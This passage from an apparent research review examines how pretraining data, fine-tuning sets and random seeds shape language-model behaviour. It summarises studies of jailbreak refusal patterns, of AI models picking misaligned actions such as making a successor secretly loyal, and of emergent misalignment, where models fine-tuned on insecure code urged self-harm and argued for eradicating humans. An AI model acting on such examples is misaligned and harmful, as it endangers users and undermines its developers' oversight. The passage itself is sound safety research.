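Among the 92 existing models, the extra features removed 1% to 16% of the error from always guessing the median score, depending on the benchmark, and architecture accounts for part of that. Composition looks minor here because the models vary so much in size, with the largest about 10,000 times the size of the smallest. A formula with only size and token count explains 85% of the variance on GSM8K and 29% on TruthfulQA. Architecture, chance and the formula's poor fit contribute to the unexplained variance, along with data. Some of the variance the formula explains is also due to better data, because newer models often have both more text and better text.

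DataDecide allows a different estimate. The recipe is the only varying factor that its small and large models share, so any agreement between their rankings must come from the recipe. The strength of that agreement gives a minimum for the share of variance the recipe explains. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the 93% success rate on ARC Easy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.98, which means the recipe explains at least 95% of the variance in the large models' scores. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 89% for MMLU, 48% for HellaSwag and 2% for SocialIQA. Data could still matter much more for SocialIQA, because the small models may be too weak to reveal its effect.

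These high shares apply to 25 usable English corpora, at one size and with one architecture, and they would change with the range of corpora. In the register study, average accuracy ranged from 35.8% for the model trained on lyrics and poems to 47.5% for the best mixture, a gap far too large to be chance. Among the five combinations, all sensible choices for a developer, average accuracy varied by just over one point, which a change of seed could plausibly produce.

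## Refusal in models that share training data but not a seed

Two language models trained on the same corpus with different seeds usually reach nearly the same loss and average benchmark score. They disagree much more on individual questions, and can behave very differently on inputs unlike their training data. Similarly, the pretraining corpus substantially affects how often a model refuses harmful requests, but only slightly affects which ones it refuses.

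### What stays the same when the seed changes

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, repeated the pretraining of five small language models, with 14 million to 410 million weights, until they had ten runs of each. Every run used the same text, code and settings. The seed changed only the starting weights and how the program shuffled documents into batches.

Accuracy rose at similar points in training and ended at similar levels in 48 of the 50 runs. The other two runs, both of the largest model, had sudden jumps in loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. So a seed occasionally ruins a run, but it usually makes little difference to overall accuracy.

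Agreement on individual answers was only moderate, with Cohen's kappa settling at about 0.5. Kappa is 0 when two models agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. If both models spread their answers evenly over four options, they would agree on 25% of questions by chance, and a kappa of 0.5 would mean they agree on 62.5%.

Average scores vary less between runs than single answers do, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports results from fine-tuning the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times on one task. The error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but with an unlimited supply of similar questions it would have been an estimated 0.21 points. Most of the variation came from which test questions each run happened to get right. For the larger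 version of BERT, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so those runs did differ in overall ability.

Averaging over several benchmarks has a similar effect. Allen-Zhu (2025) reports in *Physics of Language Models* that chance can change accuracy by 2 to 4% in models with 1.3 billion weights. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds gave benchmark averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. But the measured benefit of the paper's training method on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have made the method look harmful or helpful.

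### Where runs on the same data diverge

The differences can be much larger when the test inputs don't resemble the training data. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition model six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. Each run started from the same weights, and the seed affected only the order of the recordings and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

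On new audiobook recordings, the word error rate (roughly, the percentage of words the model gets wrong) differed by 0.04 points between the best and worst runs. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers, it differed by 8.57 points. A developer who chose the run with the lowest error on audiobooks, the usual test, would have picked the one with the highest error on Common Voice.

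Ginjala and colleagues also measured the gap in the model's performance between ethnic groups. Across three seeds and three levels of audio compression, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in this gap and compression for 8.3%. With 960 hours of more varied recordings, the seed mattered less than compression on most of their fairness measures. However, going from 100 to 460 hours of clean audiobook speech made the runs differ more.

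An older experiment shows how such differences can arise. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final classifying layer and the order of the training examples. On new examples of the same kind as the training data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

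They then tested sentences with the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, but the copies' accuracy on such cases ranged from 0% to 66%. A model can do equally well on the training task by using grammar or by using a shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. The training data didn't favor either solution strongly enough to make the copies agree. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later researchers found that the copies that used grammar and those that used the shortcut had settled in separate regions of low loss.

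The problem that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues raised for the determination claim therefore occurs in real training runs, although the runs agree closely on inputs that resemble their training data.

### The refusal patterns of 150 models

A model's response to a disguised harmful request is another case that training may constrain only loosely. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested how much it depends on the pretraining data and how much on chance. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse.)

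The experiment started with DataDecide's models with a billion weights, which cover 25 data recipes with three pretraining seeds each. Each of these 75 models went through the same post-training twice, with only the order of the examples changed. The post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 866,000 examples, some of which teach refusal, and preference optimization on about 378,000 pairs of answers. All 150 resulting models had learned to refuse from the same safety data.

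The test used 3,212 harmful requests worded to get past a model's safety training. Every model answered each request 20 times, and an automatic classifier judged whether each answer was a refusal. A model's non-refusal rate on a request is the percentage of its answers that were not refusals, and its refusal pattern is the list of these rates for all the requests. Chang and colleagues compared models by correlating their refusal patterns.

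Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a rate, so even two identical models would not correlate at exactly 1. The team estimated this noise by comparing two halves of each model's answers, then corrected for it. For the recipe they studied most closely, models from the same pretraining run had a raw correlation of 0.930. Two identical models would have reached about 0.944, so the corrected correlation is 0.930/0.944, or 0.985. The table gives the corrected averages for all 25 recipes.

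| What two models share, besides post-training data | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

A new pretraining seed lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data recipe as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The correlation fell at both steps for every recipe. Chang and colleagues had predicted that the recipe would matter at least as much as the seed, but it mattered less.

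These correlations give a rough estimate of how much each factor helps predict a model's refusals. Suppose each model's refusal pattern is the sum of four unrelated parts, which come from the prompts, the data recipe, the pretraining run and the post-training seed. The correlation between two models is then the share of variance that comes from the parts they have in common. The prompts account for about 78% of the variance, because most models comply with some prompts and few comply with others. The recipe accounts for 3%, the pretraining run for 17% and the post-training seed for less than 2%.

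Under these assumptions, a perfect predictor of each recipe's average pattern would explain only about 81% of the variance in a single model's pattern. Someone who ignored the pretraining data and knew only which prompts are difficult for models in general could explain 78%.

The pattern also identifies the run a model came from. For all 75 pretraining runs, the team could match the two models from the same run by their patterns alone. Fifty randomly chosen prompts were enough to do this 98% of the time. When the team tried to identify the recipe of a model from an unfamiliar run, they were right for 24 of 50 models. Guessing would be right about 4% of the time, so the pattern does reflect the recipe, but much less strongly than it reflects the run.

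The classifier makes many mistakes, mostly by counting refusals as compliance. If it repeated the same mistake on two very similar models, it could make them look more alike than they are. To check this, two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written each one. Under these labels, refusal patterns from the same pretraining run still correlated more closely, by 0.156 (interval 0.036 to 0.294). The effect is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the classifier, although its size under human labels is uncertain.

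### Why the overall rate depends more on the data

A model's overall non-refusal rate is the average of its rates on all the prompts. After correcting for the classifier's errors, Chang and colleagues estimated that the 150 models averaged about 28%, with recipe averages from 25% to 35%. The recipe accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%.

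The table compares these shares with those for the refusal pattern. The pattern shares come from the rough calculation above, after excluding the 78% of variance common to all the models.

| Source of difference between models | Refusal pattern | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 14% | 49% |
| Pretraining run | 78% | 32% |
| Post-training seed | 7% | 19% |

Both columns can be right because a correlation between patterns doesn't depend on each model's average. In an invented example, two models are trained with recipe A and a third with recipe B, and all three receive four prompts. The entries are non-refusal rates in percent.

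| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A, first run | 90 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Recipe A, second run | 90 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Recipe B | 80 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 30 |

Here the recipe fully determines the overall rate, since both models from recipe A fail to refuse 40% of the time. But every pair of models has the same correlation, 0.64, so two models that share a recipe have failure patterns no more alike than two that don't. The correlation is above zero only because all three models fail to refuse prompt 1. Each model is also weak on a different one of prompts 2, 3 and 4.

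In the real models, a run that refuses unusually rarely on some prompts can refuse unusually often on others, and these differences largely cancel in an average over 3,212 prompts. A recipe that makes refusal slightly less likely on most prompts lowers the average, because its small effects mostly go in the same direction. The differences between runs don't cancel completely, so the pretraining run still accounts for about a third of the variance in the overall refusal rate.

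A share of 49% is modest for predicting a single model's overall rate. On the classifier's scale, one model's rate typically differs from its recipe's average by 3.4 points, while the recipe averages have a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

This makes comparisons between recipes unreliable when each has only one model. Chang and colleagues found that 23% of such comparisons ranked two recipes in the opposite order from their six-model averages. Using three pretraining runs per recipe reduces the typical error to 2 points. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) similarly advises preferring one pretraining dataset to another only if the difference in accuracy is larger than the variation between seeds.

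The 49% estimate is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 12% to 70%, and the interval for the pretraining run, from 16% to 59%, overlaps most of it. The estimate also depends on the classifier. With a second classifier, the standard deviations were 1.7 points for the recipe, 2.4 for the pretraining run and 1.8 for the post-training seed, which puts the recipe's share of the variance at only about 24%. When the two classifiers disagreed, human annotators agreed with the second about 60% of the time, so there is little reason to prefer the 49% estimate.

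On harmless requests, where a refusal is a mistake, the recipe's share falls to about 11% and the pretraining run's share rises to about 73%. So the effect of the data depends on the kind of request, even for overall rates.

### Repeating a run with the same seed

If the seed caused the differences between runs, repeating a run with its original seed should reproduce its refusal pattern. Chang and colleagues tested this by pretraining one of the models twice more with the same data, settings, data order and starting weights, down to the last bit. They then gave both new models the same post-training as the others.

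Patterns from the original run and the two reruns, which shared a seed, correlated at 0.844 on average. For this recipe, the correlation was 0.814 between models with different pretraining seeds and 0.985 between models from a single pretraining run, so sharing the seed closed less than a fifth of the gap between those two figures. On harmless requests, same-seed runs correlated less (0.819) than runs with different seeds (0.851).

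The remaining differences start with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Graphics processors split large sums into parts that can finish in a different order each time, and a seed doesn't control that order.

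In a short test with three runs from the same seed, nearly all the blocks of weights differed after one update, by a few millionths of the size of the weights. After 100 updates, the difference was about 2%. After a full rerun of 69,369 updates, the distance from the original model was 94% of the distance between two models with different seeds.

Refusal patterns can differ even when the equipment is the same. The two reruns used the same type of processor and the same software, yet their patterns correlated at only 0.851. That was not detectably higher than the 0.839 correlation between the first rerun and the original, which DataDecide's developers had trained on other hardware.

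These reruns contradict the strongest form of the determination claim, because the models refused different requests even though the dataset, architecture, training settings and seed were the same. The claim is more accurate for averages, since both reruns had almost the same final loss and average benchmark score as the original models.

Developers can make a training run exactly repeatable by forcing the processors to add numbers in a fixed order, but its outcome can still be hard to predict. If a rounding difference can lead to almost entirely different weights, adding or removing one document probably can too. The effect of that document on a single model's refusal pattern would then be mostly due to chance, and a predictor could at best estimate its average effect over many runs.

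### Safety data, similar corpora and small models

The finding that the run matters more than the data applies only to pretraining data. Chang and colleagues repeated the post-training of three models built from one recipe, this time using safety examples from other public sources. Among the new models, sharing a pretraining run still made refusal patterns more alike. But the patterns of two models from the same pretraining run trained on different safety data correlated at only 0.558, so changing the safety data altered the pattern far more than a new pretraining run did.

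The 25 pretraining recipes also resemble one another. All of them come from five families of mostly web-based English corpora, and nobody designed them to change how often models refuse. A wider range of corpora would probably increase the share of the variance that comes from the data, as adding recipe D did in the hypothetical experiment on borderline requests.

*ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a Turkish language model with 151 million weights. Three seeds trained on identical data produced 3, 9 and 18 failures in 50 trials of one behavior test, so the effects of small differences between versions of the data were hard to tell from chance. Filling a gap in the data had a predictable effect. When the developers added a kind of refusal example that had been missing, correct refusals of unfamiliar wordings rose from 34 to 64 out of 64, and the improvement held across seeds.

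It is unclear how the results of the 150-model study would change with scale. The team expected the effect of the pretraining run to shrink steadily as models grew. For the one recipe they tested at three sizes, sharing a run raised the correlation by 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion. These sizes span too small a range to extrapolate to the models behind commercial assistants. The study is a preprint, and its post-training stopped before reinforcement learning.

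## Political stances and alignment traced to the pretraining corpus

The refusal study was not designed to compare corpora that express different views or portray AI differently. Researchers can test whether models inherit dispositions from a corpus by measuring the same disposition in the text and the model, or by changing the text and retraining. Political stance suits the first approach because a person or a classifier can rate the text and the model's output on the same scale.

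### Measuring stances in corpora and models

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compares three open models whose training data do not overlap: Pythia, trained on the Pile; Falcon 2, trained on the web corpus RefinedWeb; and OLMo 3, trained on Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3. The paper measures the stances in each corpus in three steps.

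1. Draw a random sample of 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from each of the others, leaving out code, mathematics and text that isn't in English.
2. Use two language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.
3. Use another language model to judge whether a document supports or opposes each of eight policies, such as expanded social welfare or restrictive migration.

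A corpus's stance on a policy is $(S-O)/(S+O)$, where $S$ is the number of documents that support the policy and $O$ is the number that oppose it. The stance runs from −1 to 1. In the RefinedWeb sample, 839 documents support expanded environmental protection and 217 oppose it, so the stance is 622/1,056, or 0.59.

About 5% of the pretraining documents had a political lean, and left-leaning ones were 1.66 to 2.55 times as common as right-leaning ones. The true ratio may be higher, because the classifier that labeled the documents found only 59% of left-leaning articles, compared with 75% of right-leaning ones, in a test on news articles with human labels.

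The team measured the models' stances with 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. One statement proposes free childcare for at least three days a week. Each model responded to six versions of every statement under 12 different instructions, 30 times each, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. The team then averaged the answers for each policy to get a stance on the same scale from −1 to 1.

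Ceron and colleagues then correlated each model's eight stances with the eight stances in its training data. The correlation averaged 0.88 over seven model-dataset pairs and ranged from 0.91 to 0.96 in the five pairs with versions of OLMo 3. It was 0.88 for Falcon 2 and 0.66 for Pythia, and the team attributes Pythia's low figure to its many invalid answers.

### What the correlation of 0.88 rests on

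Each correlation rests on eight points, one per policy. Fisher's transform gives a confidence interval for a correlation $r$ from $n$ points by converting it to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For a correlation of 0.88 across eight policies, Fisher's z-transformation gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.98. The data's stances could explain between 21% and 96% of the variance in the model's stances. Ceron and colleagues report the same interval for Falcon 2 and describe the intervals as tight, though they seem wide. Averaging over seven pairs reduces the uncertainty less than it would if the pairs were independent, because all seven use the same eight policies and five come from one model family.

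The wide interval is a lesser weakness. The table gives the stances in two of the corpora, calculated from the team's document counts.

| Policy | Supporters lean | RefinedWeb | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | Left | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Liberal society | Left | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Expanded social welfare | Left | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | Left | 0.21 | 0.17 |
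| Restrictive migration | Right | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| Law and order | Right | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Restrictive financial policy | Right | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Liberal economic policy | Right | −0.49 | −0.47 |

Both corpora lean left on all eight policies. A hypothetical model that leans left equally on every policy, with a stance of 0.5 on the first four and −0.5 on the last four, would have stances that correlate with RefinedWeb's at 0.91, higher than Falcon 2's 0.88. So Falcon 2's correlation is what one would expect if the corpus and the model both lean left overall, and it doesn't show that the model's stance on any particular policy follows the data.

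The stances measured in the two corpora are also almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997. Falcon 2's correlation with its own corpus is 0.88, so its correlation with the Pile must lie between 0.84 and 0.91, even though it was not trained on the Pile. The method therefore can't identify which of the two corpora a model was trained on, and stances this similar can't explain why Pythia and Falcon 2 differ.

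All of these correlations are across policies within a single model. Predicting the effect of a new corpus requires comparing models trained on corpora with different stances, but the stances of the four pretraining corpora correlate at 0.96 on average. Although the corpora differ reliably in how strong their stances are on foreign and economic policy, a test on those two policies could compare only three model families, which also differ in size, architecture and amount of training.

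Ceron and colleagues call the link associative and say it doesn't establish what would happen if someone altered the data. They cite a similar correlation that Xu and colleagues (2025) found between models' views on US Supreme Court cases and training text about those cases.

### Changing how the corpus portrays AI

*Alignment Pretraining* made a controlled change to the training data, which the political study lacks, although it examines AI behavior rather than politics. Tice and colleagues trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining. They trained one model on the ordinary corpus. For a second, they used a keyword list to filter out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9% of the pretraining documents. For others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, to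 the ordinary corpus. In these documents, AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved either well or badly.

The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' specification or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The misalignment rate is the percentage of questions on which the model picks the bad action. For the 2,671 questions based on articles, the synthetic documents described similar situations, with about 2,800 documents per question for each kind of behavior. The other 1,503 questions came from textbook material and had no synthetic documents written from them.

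All the models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and preference optimization on about 270,000 pairs of answers. The table gives misalignment rates in percent, measured after post-training and without a system prompt.

| Pretraining text | Articles, before | Articles, after | Textbooks, before | Textbooks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
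| Ordinary corpus | 44.7 | 34.9 | 39.6 | 29.2 |
| AI discussion filtered out | 30.9 | 30.8 | 21.7 | 24.6 |
| Good AI, throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| Good AI, midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 | 4.3 | 21.6 |
| Good AI, last billion tokens | 0.9 | 15.2 | 0.6 | 12.6 |
| Bad AI, throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 40.1 | 19.0 |
| Bad AI, midtraining only | 67.2 | 44.6 | 59.8 | 37.9 |
| Bad AI, last billion tokens | 73.5 | 45.7 | 67.9 | 39.0 |

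On the article questions, models trained on the ordinary corpus and models trained on the corpus with good AI throughout differ by 36 points before post-training and 22 points after. The gap on the textbook questions is about as large, so the models did more than memorize answers to particular situations, although the textbook questions have the same two-option format and concern the same kinds of risk.

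The 45% starting point is close to the 50% that random choice between two options gives, so the model trained on the ordinary corpus had barely any preference before post-training. The good documents may have given the model a preference where it had almost none, in which case the drop to 9% is weak evidence that ordinary web text makes models misaligned. The comparison with the filtered corpus is better evidence for that, but it shows a smaller effect, only 4 points on the article questions after post-training.

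I find the rows for bad AI the most instructive for prediction. Before post-training, a corpus with 1% text about badly behaved AI produced a worse model, roughly as a forecaster would expect. After post-training, the model trained with these documents throughout had a misalignment rate of 27%, compared with 35% for the model trained without them. When the documents appeared only at the end, the rate was 46%, even though that model had seen about a tenth as many of them. So whether the documents raised or lowered misalignment after post-training depended on when they appeared, which a summary of the corpus would leave out.

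Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may remove bad behavior more easily if the model was exposed to it early, but they have no firm explanation. Chance could also contribute, because they trained only one model per condition and their error bars cover variation between prompts, not between seeds. In the refusal study, a single model's overall rate typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.4 points, so chance would typically shift the difference between two single models by about 5 points. If Tice and colleagues' test is similarly noisy, chance can't produce a 22-point gap, but it could produce much of the 8-point reversal.

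A rough summary of a dataset can miss details that matter. Midtraining on fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, worked much less well than midtraining on the documents about high-stakes choices, even though "text that portrays AI favorably" describes both datasets.

This kind of text also doesn't account for most differences between models. The released OLMo 3 model with 7 billion weights had a misalignment rate of 15% on the same article questions. Tice and colleagues' model trained on the ordinary corpus had a rate of 35%, even though they copied most of its post-training from OLMo 3. OLMo 3 had far more pretraining data and an extra stage of reinforcement learning, and something in that combination lowered the rate nearly as much as the synthetic documents did.

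Adding good documents modestly reduced capability. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when they appeared throughout training, and to 47% when they appeared late. Some benchmarks fell further, from 85% to 74% on ARC Easy and from 66% to 55% on PIQA. Models with bad documents throughout averaged 46%, so the decline probably comes from the synthetic text in general and not from its message. With one run per condition, some of it could again be chance.

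*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes annotating about 10% of pretraining documents with first-person reflections that express the intended values, because values present from the start may persist more strongly than values added at the end. The results from *Alignment Pretraining* only partly support this. Adding good documents throughout pretraining gave the lowest misalignment rate after post-training, 13%, but adding them only in the last billion tokens gave 15% with about a tenth as much synthetic text.

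### Trait directions that form early in pretraining

Researchers can also look for inheritance inside the network. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers have found that some traits correspond to directions, called persona vectors, in the space of activations. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for four of these vectors (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B.

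To find the direction for evil, they had a checkpoint continue text about a character named Alex who intends to cause harm, and text about a harmless Alex. They averaged the activations for each kind of continuation and subtracted one average from the other. They then added this direction to the activations while the model wrote new answers (steering), and had another language model score the answers for evil.

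Usable steering directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent text. The direction for humor developed more slowly and had barely emerged by the end. Directions from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model after supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning, though their effect weakened, mostly during preference optimization.

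The cosine similarity between the early directions and those at the end of pretraining was only about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0, so the early and final directions are related. But they are about 73 degrees apart, and an early direction may steer the finished model only because part of it happens to lie along the later one.

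The pattern mostly held for Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. One exception was the evil trait, for which directions taken from checkpoints before 13 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the chat model.

The paper's summary is that "Pretraining sets the persona; post-training only tunes its volume." But predicting behavior depends on that volume, or how strongly the model expresses the persona, because a model can have a direction for evil and never give an evil answer unless someone steers it. The experiment also didn't vary the corpus, so it can't show which text produced a direction or whether different text would have made it stronger. Other researchers use such directions to forecast the effects of fine-tuning data, which is a separate question from where the directions come from.

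### What would count against inheritance

If models inherit behavior from pretraining, two models pretrained on different text and then given the same later training should still differ in the direction of that text, even on tests that don't closely resemble it. A difference that disappears or reverses after post-training, or that appears only in situations like those in the documents, would be evidence against inheritance. *Alignment Pretraining* found such a reversal with bad documents, which counts as evidence against inheritance unless it was due to chance.

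Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI came closest to a replication. They trained two copies of a model about the size of o4-mini on roughly 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, one on the good documents and the other on the bad ones. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then received OpenAI's reasoning-focused post-training, which included reinforcement learning but no safety training.

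On the original two-option questions, the model trained on good documents scored best and the one trained on bad documents scored worst, as expected, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. On most tests with more realistic conversations, the good and bad documents led to similar results. On a benchmark about concern for human well-being, the model trained on bad documents did better. On tests in which the models acted as agents, such as writing code for impossible tasks, the average scores of all three models were statistically indistinguishable.

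This is strong evidence that the effect doesn't extend far beyond similar questions, at least for this recipe. The documents came only after pretraining and in a smaller amount, so it doesn't refute the original result. The lack of safety training could have strengthened or weakened the effect.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, asked how much contrary fine-tuning data it takes to override what a model learned from documents. In their invented setting, a model picks ships for trading runs. They first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice.

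A model with about 110 billion weights was tested on cases where the two motives conflict. It followed the charter 90% of the time after training on the charter documents and chose profit 92% of the time after training on the profit documents. As in the cheese experiment, the same fine-tuning data led to different values because the earlier text differed. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favored the opposite motive cut charter-following from 90% to 13% and profit-seeking from 92% to 46%, although the documents had contained 190 million tokens.

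A forecaster would need to know the fine-tuning set almost example by example, because the documents determined the outcome only where the fine-tuning data did not.

The charter documents were also a weak substitute for demonstrations of a rule. In another experiment, the fine-tuning data demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. The large model followed the other two 53% of the time after training on the charter documents and 19% of the time without them. For a model with 27 billion weights, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank further when the team removed demonstrations of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions.

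The type of post-training also mattered. After supervised fine-tuning with ambiguous examples, a charter-trained 26-billion-parameter model was 34 points more likely to follow the charter than a control model. After reinforcement learning on the same task without written reasoning, the difference was 8 points, and both models mostly chose profit.

When the model reasoned before answering, it sometimes quoted charter phrases that it could have seen only in the documents, then chose the profitable ship anyway. The large model with 2% contrary examples still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as the model without them. The text had a lasting effect on what these models could recite and claim to value, so testing for inheritance by asking them would mislead a developer.

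## Fine-tuning sets whose effects reach beyond their content

In several experiments, an accurate description of the fine-tuning set would have led a developer to expect a very different model from the one that resulted. Yet fine-tuning sets ought to be the easiest training data to make predictions from, because they are small enough for a person to sample, read and describe accurately.

### Insecure code with and without a reason

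In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exchanges. In each one, the assistant wrote code with a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for, and gave no warning. The fine-tuned model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and argued for eradicating humans, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Betley's team used the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehavior after fine-tuning on data with a narrow flaw.

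The rate of emergent misalignment depends on the questions asked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original team picked the eight afterward because they showed interesting behavior. The 6% is therefore the fairer estimate for an ordinary question.

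*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Betley's team discovered the effect by accident. This suggests that researchers who knew the dataset well did not expect the effect, although an accidental discovery is not the same as a failed prediction.

The team also trained models on two control datasets. In one, the assistant wrote secure code. Models trained on it stayed aligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause broad misalignment. In the other, the assistant wrote nearly the same insecure code as before, but the user said it was for an educational purpose, such as a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared on the original tests.

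The educational control is the more important one for prediction. The description "six thousand programming answers with security flaws" fits both insecure datasets, and their domain proportions are the same. But in one dataset the assistant sabotages an unsuspecting user, while in the other it provides the insecure code the user asked for. A careful reader could notice this difference, but to predict its effect they would also have to know that a sentence in the request can matter more to the model's general behavior than the code itself.

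Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, offer an explanation. An ordinary assistant model is unlikely to sabotage code, so training has to change the model to make the flawed code likely, and making it more malicious in general is one way to do that. If the prompt already accounts for the flaws, the model needs to change less. They tested this by adding the system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation) "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example, then removing it for the tests. Broad misalignment fell sharply, although the models still wrote insecure code. A second system prompt, which described a model whose code often contains a subtle error, also worked, but a similarly worded prompt that did not mention an error did not.

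### Misalignment that needs a cue

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later retested the educational control in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the educational dataset and added cues from the training prompts to the test questions, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. With these cues, the model was significantly misaligned. The added sentence in the training data had therefore changed which prompts produced the misbehavior, and the original tests missed it because they lacked the cues.

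Mixing in good data had a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues combined the insecure code with ordinary helpful chat answers in different proportions. With up to 90% insecure code, misaligned answers to the usual questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. They then added a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training examples.

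| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, with the coding prompt | GPT-4.1, with the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% misaligned | 31.2% misaligned |
| 90% | 25.0% misaligned | 43.3% misaligned |

In these experiments, the proportion of bad data was a poor guide to the proportion of bad behavior, contrary to Dearnaley's expectation that a model trained on 99% good behavior would behave well about 99% of the time. GPT-4o behaved almost perfectly on ordinary questions after training on 90% insecure code, but it behaved badly on more than a fifth of the cued questions after training on 20%. On some individual questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell. Runs with six seeds at each of three key proportions showed that this was not noise, so a smooth mixture law would make wrong predictions for those questions.

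In another of their experiments, the cue was easier to guess from the data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. Someone who read the recipes might well have predicted harmful answers involving fish, but it would have been harder to predict that these would extend beyond recipes to advice about boredom.

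### Examples that look harmless one at a time

Tan and colleagues produced emergent misalignment without any harmful answers. They fine-tuned a model on questions about art, music and literature, with answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. A control dataset of popular tastes did not have this effect. The researchers suggest that the model still treats the odd answers as a sign of ill intent, but this explanation is a guess.

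*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025) reports a related effect. Fine-tuning on facts that together implied a particular persona caused broad misalignment. Domingues and colleagues list this among the cases in which every training example is innocuous. A reviewer who checked such a dataset one example at a time would find nothing to remove, because only the combination implies the persona.

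Even fine-tuning on good answers may cause some misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted ones did too, to a lesser extent. Because people wrote both sets, hidden signals from another language model can't explain the result.

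### Number sequences that pass on a trait

Language models can transmit such hidden signals. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this and named it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure, which has four steps:

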